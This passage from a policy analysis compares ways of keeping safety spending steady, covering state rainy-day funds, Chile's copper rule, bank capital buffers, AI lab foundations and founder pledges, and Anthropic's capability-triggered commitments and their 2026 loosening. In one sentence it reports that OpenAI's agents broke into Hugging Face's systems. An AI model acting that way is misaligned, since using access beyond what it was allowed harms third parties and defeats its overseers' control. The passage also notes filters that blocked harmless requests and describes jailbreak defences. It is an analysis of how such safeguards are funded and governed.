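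Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, days after the foreign office had published detailed plans to cut its aid spending by a third, after inflation, over three years. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the new government's first, was published in October. It reports that the government is on course to meet its rule for day-to-day spending with £15 billion to spare in 2029–30, and that debt should be lower in 2031–32 than it is now. Both would help meet the aid tests, but the tests use forecasts for only one year ahead, so a good forecast for 2029–30 doesn't release any money yet.

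### From a share to a fixed sum

Aid has also since become less closely tied to 0.3 percent of national income. According to UK Parliament's *Development Aid* (2026), a minister's written answer from November 24, the government has set aid budgets in pounds, using its national income forecasts at the time. It won't automatically adjust the budgets if those forecasts turn out to be wrong, so aid may end up above or below 0.3 percent in any given year.

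The minister argues that a fixed budget is less volatile and lets departments plan. That is a real benefit because aid projects, like research projects, often run for several years. In March 2026 the government published three-year aid allocations for the first time in about a decade.

As with a lab's fixed safety budget, the drawback is that the share falls when income beats the forecast. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* compares the spending plans with newer economic forecasts and finds that the government is on course to miss even the reduced target of 0.3 percent, by £412 million in 2027. The shortfall is between 4 and 5 percent of the £9.2 billion the target was expected to require. The target in the 2015 law is still 0.7 percent.

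## Do rainy-day funds keep spending steady in a downturn?

Nearly every American state has a rainy-day fund, which it fills when revenue is strong and draws on when revenue falls. The fund is meant to prevent the sudden spending cuts that strict balanced-budget rules would otherwise force. These funds helped in the last four recessions, but most were too small to prevent the bulk of the cuts, and in 2020 many states kept savings they could have used.

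A state can also save by ending the year with a surplus, but that money is hard to keep. *Essays on the Political Economy of State Government Saving* (Wagner, 1999) explains that a surplus in a state's general fund, its main account, automatically counts as revenue for the next year. A state that has $100 million left over and expects to collect $1 billion will plan to spend $1.1 billion. Money in a rainy-day fund isn't counted this way until the state decides to withdraw it.

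### How the funds work

Some states require a deposit whenever revenue exceeds a set level. Tennessee saves 10 percent of any increase in revenue over the previous year, and Louisiana saves 25 percent of revenue above the forecast, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation. Suppose a state expects $10.4 billion, up from $10 billion the year before, and collects $11 billion. It would save $100 million under Tennessee's formula and $150 million under Louisiana's. An optimistic forecast shrinks the deposit under Louisiana's formula. Maryland avoids this by comparing its most volatile income tax receipts with their ten-year average and saving some or all of the excess.

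Most states stop deposits into their rainy-day funds when the balance reaches a cap, usually between 5 and 15 percent of general fund revenue, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL 2018).

States also differ in who can take the money out. *State Rainy Day Funds and the COVID-19 Crisis*, by Walczak and Fritts, reports that in 2020 the legislature could do so in 33 states and the governor or another executive official in 24, with some states allowing both. Twelve states limited how much could come out, and eight required the state to pay it back. A state may allow withdrawals when it has a budget gap, when revenue falls short of the forecast or when the economy shrinks. But many states' conditions aren't directly tied to revenue or the economy, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *When to Use State Rainy Day Funds* (2017).

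### Did the funds help in 1990–91?

Sobel and Holcombe (1996) calculated the savings each state would have needed to keep its spending growing at the usual rate through the 1990–91 recession without raising taxes. Wagner reports that only Kansas and Hawaii had enough. Alaska and Connecticut were the least prepared, with less than 20 percent of what they needed. The test is demanding, because lawmakers may reasonably prefer to save less beforehand and make some cuts in a recession.

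States with rainy-day funds cut their spending growth less than states without them. But the clearest difference was that states requiring deposits had significantly less fiscal stress than states with other kinds of fund. Sobel and Holcombe measured fiscal stress by adding up spending cuts and tax increases. *State Rainy Day Funds and Fiscal Crises* (Douglas and Gaddie, 2002) reports that other early studies found the funds gave only limited relief.

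The limited relief does not seem to come from states relabelling money they had already saved. In *Rainy Day Funds and State Government Savings*, Knight and Levinson (1999) looked at each state's total balances, meaning the rainy-day fund and the general fund surplus together. If a state only moved $100 million from its surplus into the fund, the total would stay the same. Instead, each extra dollar deposited raised the total by a dollar. States also had higher total balances after they created a fund than before.

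Knight and Levinson could not rule out that states created funds because they already planned to save more. Comparing states with each other also gives weaker evidence than comparing them over time. In an earlier version of their work, covering 1984 to 1997, states with funds saved more than states without them, but the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Why deposits need to be compulsory

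Wagner compared each state's saving before and after it created a fund. Only one state saved significantly more per year afterward, but more than a third had significantly higher total balances. The funds seem to have worked mainly by making states keep their savings for longer. States whose funds had explicit rules for deposits and withdrawals were much more likely to benefit than states that left both to the legislature.

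Legislators have a political reason to spend savings before a recession, since the other party may be in control when it comes and decide how to use the money. Wagner found that states saved less when control of the lower house was about to change, which suggests that the outgoing majority preferred to spend the money itself.

Many states deposit whatever surplus remains at the end of the year into their rainy-day funds, so lawmakers can avoid the deposit by spending the surplus first, as ITEP, a tax policy institute, points out. A formula based on revenue growth is harder to avoid, because the state owes the deposit before lawmakers have divided up the money. But if the formula requires a deposit after only slight growth, a state may have to save when it can't afford to.

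Compulsory deposits may look more effective than they are, because states with careful lawmakers are more likely to adopt them. This could explain part of the difference between states, but it wouldn't explain why a surplus disappears more easily than money in a separate fund.

### Too small for 2001 and 2008

For years, many states treated 5 percent of spending as an adequate reserve. A 1999 study estimated that they needed about 18 percent for a three-year downturn like the one in the early 1990s, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2003), a think tank. Mattoon (2003), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that 46 states had a rainy-day fund but only four held more than 10 percent of spending. After the 2001 recession, states had about $30 billion in reserves to cover more than $250 billion in deficits, according to the think tank's *Rainy Day Funds*.

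States entered the next recession with record reserves, close to 11 percent of spending including ordinary surpluses. But in the mid-2000s, 21 states had reached their savings targets and stopped making deposits while revenue was still growing, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Having a Rainy Day Fund But Not Knowing How to Spend It* (2016). They had set those targets at a politically acceptable percentage, with little regard to how much revenue they might lose. Most of these states later had to rely more heavily on spending cuts and tax increases.

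State general fund revenue fell by 8 percent in the 2009 budget year and another 2.5 percent in 2010, according to the National Association of State Budget Officers' *Spring 2025 Fiscal Survey* (2025). A typical state that held its spending flat would have been short by 8 percent of a year's revenue in the first year and a little over 10 percent in the second. The total is about 18 percent, the same as the 1999 estimate. A rainy-day fund of 5 percent would have run out after seven or eight months.

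After 2007, more than 70 percent of states drew on their rainy-day funds, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Why and How States Should Strengthen Their Rainy Day Funds*. The reserves prevented over $20 billion in service cuts and tax increases, a modest share of what states needed. Federal aid did more, closing an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the shortfalls, according to the Center for American Progress (2016), a think tank. The Volcker Alliance's *Rainy Day Fund Strategies* reports that the funds had fallen to 1.6 percent of spending by 2010.

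### Cuts in 2020, with money in the bank

The pandemic recession exposed a different weakness. According to a later NASBO report, *Fiscal Survey of States* (White, 2026), 19 states made midyear budget cuts in the 2020 budget year because revenue had fallen short. Yet the median rainy-day fund grew slightly, from 7.9 percent of spending in 2019 to 8.4 percent in 2020.

Some of the 19 states may have had little to withdraw, and some of the others may have avoided cuts by using their funds. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Should Improve the Design of Their Rainy Day Funds* also concludes that many states with reserves don't use them assertively even when they need them most. Caution was understandable in the spring of 2020, because nobody knew how long the pandemic would last or how much federal aid would come. A state that emptied its fund in the first three months might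 have had nothing left for a second bad year.

The second bad year never came. Federal money and a fast recovery helped states collect $416 billion in unexpected surpluses between 2020 and 2023. In hindsight, they could have safely spent more of their reserves in 2020 and made fewer cuts.

States put some of those surpluses into their rainy-day funds, which are now far larger than before 2008. The funds held $191 billion at the end of the 2025 budget year, a record in dollars. The median fund peaked at 14.9 percent of spending in 2024, then fell to 13.5 percent in 2025 and an estimated 13.1 percent in 2026. White attributes the decline mostly to spending growing faster than the funds, rather than to widespread withdrawals.

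Pew Charitable Trusts measures the same decline in days in *States’ Rainy Day Fund Capacity—and With it, Their Fiscal Flexibility—Continues to Decline* (2026). The median state could have run on its fund alone for 54.5 days in 2024 and 47.8 days in 2025, and the figure fell again in 2026. If the 2009 and 2010 revenue losses were repeated, a fund of 13.1 percent could hold spending flat until about halfway through the second year.

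States' reserves vary widely around the median. Wyoming had enough to cover 320 days of spending in 2025, while New Jersey couldn't cover one, according to News From The States' *State savings weaken, budget pressures increase, analysis warns*. Connecticut was one of the two worst-prepared states in 1990, but its reserves are now more than 40 percent above the national median, according to Phaneuf (2026), in *CT's budget safety net is growing as other states' shrink*.

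Eight states drew on their rainy-day funds during the 2026 budget year, although revenue was meeting or beating the forecast in 38 states when NASBO surveyed them. Revenue was below forecast in 11 states, so these withdrawals may have been justified. But a state that uses its savings while the economy is growing will have less for the next recession.

### Chile's structural rule

A rainy-day fund usually saves part of an unusually good year's revenue. Chile's rule, adopted in 2001, goes further by basing the whole budget on an estimate of the revenue the government would collect if the economy were on its long-run trend and copper sold at its long-run price. The government sets spending to match that estimate, adjusted for a target surplus or deficit. It saves the extra revenue in a boom and draws on savings in a slump.

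Panels of outside experts supply the two estimates. Each member of the copper panel predicts the average copper price over the next ten years, and the government drops the highest and lowest predictions and averages the rest. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel considers these panels the key innovation.

In an invented example, a country collects $30 billion in ordinary taxes when its economy is on trend, plus $3 billion for each dollar in the price of a pound of copper. The panel puts the long-run copper price at $2, and the target is a balanced budget. Copper sells for $4 in the boom and $1.50 in the slump, when a recession also reduces ordinary taxes to $28 billion.

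| In billions of dollars | Boom | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxes | 30 | 28 |
| Copper revenue | 12 | 4.5 |
| Actual revenue | 42 | 32.5 |
| Long-run revenue, which sets spending | 36 | 36 |
| Saved (+) or withdrawn (−) | +6 | −3.5 |

A government that spent everything it collected would have to cut spending by 23 percent in the slump. Under the rule, spending stays the same and $2.5 billion remains in the fund.

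The result depends heavily on the panel. If its members conclude from the boom that the long-run price is $3, the government can spend $39 billion a year. It then saves only $3 billion in the boom and needs $6.5 billion in the slump, so the fund runs out.

Chile's rule worked well in its first big test. The government ran surpluses of more than 7 percent of GDP in both 2006 and 2007, and its stabilisation fund held about $20 billion by the end of 2008. Frankel recounts that President Michelle Bachelet had low approval ratings in June 2008, partly because people resented the government's refusal to spend the soaring copper receipts. When the global recession arrived, the government withdrew about $9 billion from the fund in 2009 and increased public spending by well over 10 percent after inflation. Bachelet's ratings rose sharply.

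The government originally aimed for a structural surplus (the surplus it would have in a normal year) of 1 percent of GDP, but lowered the target to 0.5 percent for 2008 and zero for 2009. By a later calculation, it ran a structural deficit of about 3 percent in 2009. A committee led by the economist Vittorio Corbo reviewed the rule in 2010. According to the Chilean think tank Libertad y Desarrollo, a series of arbitrary changes, most of them meant to allow more spending in the downturn, was by then damaging the rule's credibility.

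The panel's estimate of the long-run copper price also rose with the market, from about $1 a pound for the 2006 budget to about $3 for the 2012 budget. The experts may well have been right that the long-run price had risen, but the higher estimate also allowed the government to spend far more of its copper revenue.

Later governments aimed for deficits and sometimes missed even those targets. In 2024 the structural deficit was more than 3 percent of GDP, against a target of 1.9 percent, and less than $5 billion was left in the stabilisation fund. Chile set up an independent fiscal council in 2019 to monitor the rule, but the council can only warn the government. Independent panels protected the estimates from politicians, but ministers could still change the target or fail to meet it.

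### Why banks didn't use their buffers

Banks have a similar problem with capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. If a recession leaves a bank short of capital, it may cut lending, which makes the recession worse. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators therefore agreed on a countercyclical capital buffer. When lending is growing unusually fast, a country's regulator can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. In a downturn, it can remove the requirement immediately.

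For example, a bank with £100 billion in risk-weighted assets and a 1 percent buffer has to hold an extra £1 billion in capital. When the regulator releases the buffer, the bank can use that £1 billion to absorb losses or support new loans. If its remaining capital requirement is 10 percent, £1 billion can support £10 billion in risk-weighted lending.

In December 2019 the Bank of England decided to keep Britain's bank capital buffer at around 2 percent in normal times, without waiting for a lending boom. The buffer was still at 1 percent when the pandemic arrived, and in March 2020 the Bank cut it to zero and cancelled the increase. Many other regulators had little to release because, like the states with small rainy-day funds, they had not built up enough in good times. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, and most euro countries had set theirs at or near zero.

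Banks also have a permanent buffer, the capital conservation buffer. They can use it in bad times, but doing so triggers automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. In 2020 regulators in many countries encouraged banks to use their buffers, but few did. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, reported in 2021 that banks with little capital above their buffers tended to lend less than other banks, apparently to avoid using the buffers.

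A bank has reason to do this because using the buffer restricts its dividends, investors may take it as a sign of trouble, and the bank doesn't know how soon the regulator will want the buffer rebuilt. The pandemic was only a partial test, though, because government support kept losses low and most banks never needed their buffers.

Removing a requirement avoids much of this reluctance. When a regulator cuts the countercyclical buffer to zero, a bank can use the capital without falling below any official threshold or facing limits on its dividends. Allowing banks to fall below a threshold that stays in place seems to help much less.

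### How hard should it be to spend the money?

*State fiscal crises*, a study of American states, finds that neither having a rainy-day fund nor having a larger one significantly predicted how much fiscal stress a state suffered. The funds that helped had strong withdrawal rules. If withdrawals are too easy, lawmakers can empty a fund before a recession. States whose spending had risen faster in good years also had more stress, so a fund can't make up for a budget that grows too fast.

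Some strong rules make a fund hard to use even in a recession. Several states require more than a simple majority to withdraw money, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues that this discourages legislators from even proposing a withdrawal, because they doubt they can get the votes.

The two findings are compatible if a strong rule is one that limits when lawmakers can withdraw money, rather than how many of them must agree. For example, a state could allow withdrawals by simple majority, but only once revenue has fallen 3 percent below its long-run trend. Pew Charitable Trusts recommends tying withdrawals to swings in revenue or the economy. A budget gap is a worse condition for withdrawals, since lawmakers can create one by cutting taxes or raising spending.

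A requirement to refill a fund can also discourage officials from using it. In 2003 Washington, DC had to replace any withdrawal in full the following year. If it took out $100 million in the first year of a two-year recession, it would have to put $100 million back in the second, when revenue was still low. The DC Fiscal Policy Institute (2003) expected officials to make only modest withdrawals as a result. At the time, 39 of the 45 states with a fund had no refill requirement and typically began saving again when their finances recovered. That is a much better time to refill a fund, though a state with no rule may put it off indefinitely.

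The evidence favours funds with compulsory deposits, a cap based on the losses of a severe recession, withdrawals that depend on measured revenue, and refilling that starts with the recovery. An AI lab's reserve would need much the same features. Even good rules need enforcement, however, and the Volcker Alliance notes that states face no penalty for skipping deposits or spending the money as they please.

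## Is safety money safer when it is held as company stock?

Once a company has given stock to a separate foundation, the company's managers can't later move it to another budget. But the stock is worth less when the company does badly, which is also when the company's own safety budget is under pressure. The biggest such holdings come from OpenAI and Anthropic, though some of the shares still belong to the people who promised them.

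### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and spends

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019. In a restructuring announced on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, in the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price goes. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so if it issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040 for the warrant to pay out. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's stock was valued at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, about a sixth of its wealth on paper, according to EconoTimes'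 *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

At the restructuring, the Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the risks of AI. OpenAI presented the link to its own success as an advantage, since the Foundation's stake gains value as the company grows. But the Foundation gave no time frame, as Fortune (2026) noted, so it could delay the spending for years without breaking its commitment. Charity law requires the Foundation to use its assets for its charitable purposes, but doesn't specify how much it must spend on AI safety in a given year.

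In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, expected it to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on all its programmes, but Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* gives no separate figure for safety. *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba) reports that in June the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants across four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, whereas Anthropic's safety compute alone cost very roughly $245 million in a single quarter.

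Other causes received more. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. Together with the resilience grants, these awards come to about $405 million, or 0.3 percent of what the Foundation's stock was worth at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away only $41 million in 2025.

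A slow start is understandable, because the Foundation was still hiring the people who would run it. But at $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend $25 billion, even if all its grants counted toward that total. It would need less than four years if it paid out 5 percent of its stock each year, or about $7 billion.

### What Anthropic's founders have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, as chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Before the company went public, their combined stock was worth about $99 billion and the pledge nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

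The pledge is not legally binding. The company's filing calls it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). A founder could wait 30 years, or give everything to malaria research, and still keep the pledge. Founders have little reason to delay giving for fear of losing control of Anthropic, because that control rests largely on a special share, as Mowshowitz notes.

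Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a separate Public Benefit Fund. Faisal considers this the firmest of Anthropic's charitable promises because the company has already set the shares aside.

The table shows how much the value of these promises changed around the time of Anthropic's listing. Each amount is the number of shares multiplied by the share price.

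| Date in 2026 | Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | about $59 | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| November 18, offer price | $83 | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| November 19, first close | about $97 | $131 billion | $82 billion |
| November 23 | $87.64 | $118 billion | $74 billion |
| December 4 | about $120 | $162 billion | $102 billion |

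The Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* gives the first-day price, and Forlini gives the December price. Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that the shares fell below $83 in between. The founders' pledge therefore lost about $19 billion or more within a week of the listing, then gained at least $50 billion by December 4, which is faster than any research programme could sensibly shrink and grow.

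### A 40 percent fall in the share price

Suppose a foundation owns 100 million shares in a lab, worth $100 each, and sells 5 percent of them a year to pay for safety research. Its holding is worth $10 billion and its yearly budget is $500 million. If the share price falls to $60, the holding is worth $6 billion and the budget falls to $300 million.

The foundation could maintain its grants by selling more shares. To raise $500 million at $60 a share, it would have to sell 8.3 million shares instead of the 5 million needed at $100. If the price later rises 67 percent and returns to $100, the extra 3.3 million shares would have been worth $333 million, so protecting one year's research leaves less for later years.

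Now suppose the shares belong to the invented lab that missed its revenue forecast by 20 percent. The lab had planned to spend $1.88 billion on safety, which with the foundation's $500 million makes $2.38 billion. What remains after both the revenue miss and the fall in the share price depends on the lab's own rule:

- If the lab promised a fixed sum, total safety funding falls by 8 percent, to $2.18 billion.
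- If it promised 3 percent of revenue, the total falls by 24 percent, to $1.80 billion.
- If safety gets a share of what is left after contracts, the total falls by 65 percent, to $0.84 billion.

In the last two cases, the foundation and the lab's safety team lose money at the same time, so the foundation can replace the team's lost funding only by selling more of its shares while their price is low.

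A 40 percent fall in share price is well within the normal range for a technology company. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. That year Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from a Facebook co-founder's fortune, gave $350 million to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned.

OpenAI's recent trouble shows a milder version of the problem. When the company lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, a 26 percent stake lost $39 billion, more than the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. New share sales have probably reduced the Foundation's stake, so its loss would be somewhat smaller. But both valuations are OpenAI's asking prices, and even the lower one is far above its $500 billion valuation in October 2025. The Foundation can easily afford everything it has promised so far,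 so a fall in the share price would threaten its future ambitions more than its current grants.

### How to smooth the payout

Universities have long had to decide how much to spend from endowments whose value keeps changing. Many pay out about 5 percent of the endowment's average value over the last three years, so one bad year affects only a third of the average. Yale has used a different formula, which bases most of each year's payout on the previous year's payout, adjusted for inflation, and the rest on the endowment's value.

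The table applies three rules to the foundation in the example. Its holding has been worth $10 billion for several years, falls to $6 billion just before year 1, and stays there. For simplicity, the example assumes no inflation and enough growth to replace whatever the foundation spends.

| Payout in millions of dollars | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of current value | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
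| 5% of three-year average | 500 | 433 | 367 | 300 | 300 |
| 80% of last year's payout, plus 20% of what 5% of current value would give | 500 | 460 | 428 | 402 | 382 |

Both smoothing rules give researchers time to finish projects and look for other funders. The last one cuts the budget by only 8 percent in the first year, but it spends 7.7 percent of the holding to do so. Smoothing spreads a loss over several years but doesn't reduce it, so if the price never recovers, the foundation will have used up capital it needed later.

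Smoothing also delays increases in grants, which matters a lot for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. If a holding is worth $2 billion for two years and then $10 billion in the third, 5 percent of the three-year average is $233 million, less than half of the $500 million that 5 percent of the current value would provide. If the price rose because the lab's models suddenly became much more capable, the foundation would be holding back money just when safety research had become more urgent. It could avoid this by averaging only when the value falls, or by allowing extra grants when models reach a measured level of capability.

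### Universities often paid less than their rules implied

A smoothing rule works only if trustees follow it. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner, 2014) compares American universities' payouts with what their own stated rules implied. After market losses, universities cut payouts by more than the rules required, and they did not make up for it by raising payouts above the rules after gains.

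In the example, the three-year average would allow $433 million in the first year after the fall. A board that behaved like these universities would pay out less, even though the rule is meant to protect spending in such a year.

One explanation is that university leaders care about the size of the endowment for its own sake. The extra cuts were especially large when the endowment was close to its value at the start of the president's term, as if presidents didn't want to leave behind a smaller endowment than they inherited. Caution could also explain some of the cuts, since nobody knows during a crash whether prices will fall further. Either way, the losses led the universities to cut staff.

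University endowments are spread over many investments, so a foundation that holds one company's stock would face larger losses and probably be more tempted to hold back spending. It could reduce that temptation by promising multi-year grants, because a signed grant is harder to cut than a payout rate.

### What happened to the FTX Future Fund's grantees

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of safety funding disappearing along with a donor's company. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund with colleagues in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and had committed about $160 million by September.

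In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some people counting on the grants had already hired staff or left jobs.

Grantees that had already been paid could still lose the money, because the people running a bankruptcy can try to recover gifts a company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

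Other funders could replace only part of the loss. Open Philanthropy, the main alternative, invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply, but paused most new commitments to similar work while it decided how selective it now had to be.

FTX's executives had misused customers' deposits, so the case is poor evidence of how often an honest company's foundation would fail. The Future Fund also had no large endowment and relied on its donors for continued funding. In that respect it was more like the Anthropic founders' pledge than the OpenAI Foundation, which already owns its shares.

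### Should a foundation sell its shares?

A foundation can protect itself against a fall in one company's stock by selling some of that stock and buying other investments. If the foundation in the example had moved half of its $10 billion into investments that fell by only 10 percent, it would have $7.5 billion after the crash instead of $6 billion, and its 5 percent payout would be $375 million.

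Some holders can sell their stock more easily than others. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's board through special voting rights, so it could probably sell part of its stake without losing control. But OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares on a stock exchange until 2027. Anthropic's shares are already listed, although founders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

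Selling company stock for safer assets means a lower return if the company does well. In 2024, the administrators of FTX sold the exchange's stake of roughly 8 percent in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Even after heavy dilution, that stake would now be worth many times as much.

There is also a serious argument for keeping AI stock. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2019) argues that a charity may do more good by investing in companies whose activities it wants to counteract, because those investments pay the most when the problem is worst. If AI improves faster than expected, AI companies' shares will probably rise and safety researchers will have more to do. A foundation that holds those shares would then have more money to give the researchers.

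Holding safety money as company stock works less well when the share price falls for reasons that don't make AI safer. In late 2026, for example, AI became more capable while OpenAI's prospects worsened. Shares in several AI companies would protect a foundation better than shares in one. On December 4, when reports of OpenAI's slow sales helped push down other AI-related stocks, Anthropic's shares barely moved. But a collapse in demand for AI would probably lower all these companies' share prices.

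### Can the holder fund the company's critics?

An outside funder can make multi-year grants without asking a lab for money each year, and pay for work the lab would rather not see. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

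Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would increasingly depend on those companies' valuations. The projection covers giving to all causes, and nobody has promised a specific share of it to safety.

The OpenAI Foundation is much less of an outsider than Coefficient. It plans to support independent organisations that test AI models, but at the restructuring all but one of its directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation's shareholding gives it another reason for caution. If a critic's findings delayed an important model and OpenAI's shares fell by 1 percent, the Foundation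 would lose about $1.4 billion on its end-2025 holding, more than the minimum it expected to spend on all its programmes in a year.

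## Do commitments tied to capability hold when the trigger arrives?

An if-then commitment should survive a downturn better than a share pledge, because what the lab must do doesn't depend on its income. But the lab usually decides whether the trigger has been reached, and it can rewrite the promise before then. The record so far is short and mixed. Anthropic put its promised safeguards in place in 2025, then dropped its promise to pause in 2026, before the next trigger was reached. OpenAI slowed work on a model in August 2026 partly because its own policy required it to. The other slowdowns that year were mostly new decisions.

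### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has four parts. For weapons, Anthropic's 2025 policy worked roughly like this:

- **Threshold:** the model can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Test:** researchers measure, for example, how much better novices do at relevant tasks with the model than without it.
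- **Safeguard:** filters block dangerous answers, and security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model.
- **Delay:** if the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops training stronger ones.

The release rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies at a threshold called High. At a higher threshold, Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, because a very capable model can do damage from inside the lab.

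In 2023, METR proposed policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, and Anthropic published the first one that September. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, describes the general form. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying if it needs more time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine gave conditions for halting a release. Amazon's, Naver's and xAI's were among the nine but gave no conditions for halting development.

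Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) lists three original aims of such policies: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about which capabilities are dangerous. By this account, a long voluntary pause was never a main aim.

### The first trigger at Anthropic

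In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low, so it switched on the safeguards its policy required, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Karnofsky calls the result a partial success.

The success was in resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers prioritized better filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Engineers had to build the filters into products and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners selling the model on their own platforms had to run the filters too. Many of these people had different managers and more pressing work. Karnofsky believes that a public goal with the leadership's support got them to cooperate, and that Anthropic would not have protected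 its models as well without something like the policy.

Security went less well, partly because staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it required much less. The company worked hard on limiting how much data could leave its network, which makes a large model harder to copy. Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller security work as a result.

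More than nine months after the trigger arrived, and even after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the model's risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", where a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The next thresholds were much harder to prepare for. One was a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and another was a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic, at that point, to protect its models from hackers working for governments. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly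 for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic's policy had been a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (quoted in Williams and Freund, 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a much narrower one. The table combines the account of the older versions by Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, with the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

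| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The safeguards for the next level are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The required safeguards are not ready | A rival has passed or is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
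| 3.0, February 2026 | It has a very capable model and a clear lead, or all rivals with such models have strong safeguards, and it can't yet show that its own are adequate | Any other situation, as long as it keeps its ASL-3 safeguards |

Under the first two versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause unless it could point to an exception. Version 3.0 lets it continue unless one of two special situations applies. Both are hard to establish, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

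The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had already loosened some of the tests. It replaced comprehensive testing every three months with testing after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was still far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had good reasons for both changes, since frequent testing left less time for better testing and fixed tests could miss new dangers. But whether a model has reached a threshold is easier to dispute when it depends on an argument instead of a test score.

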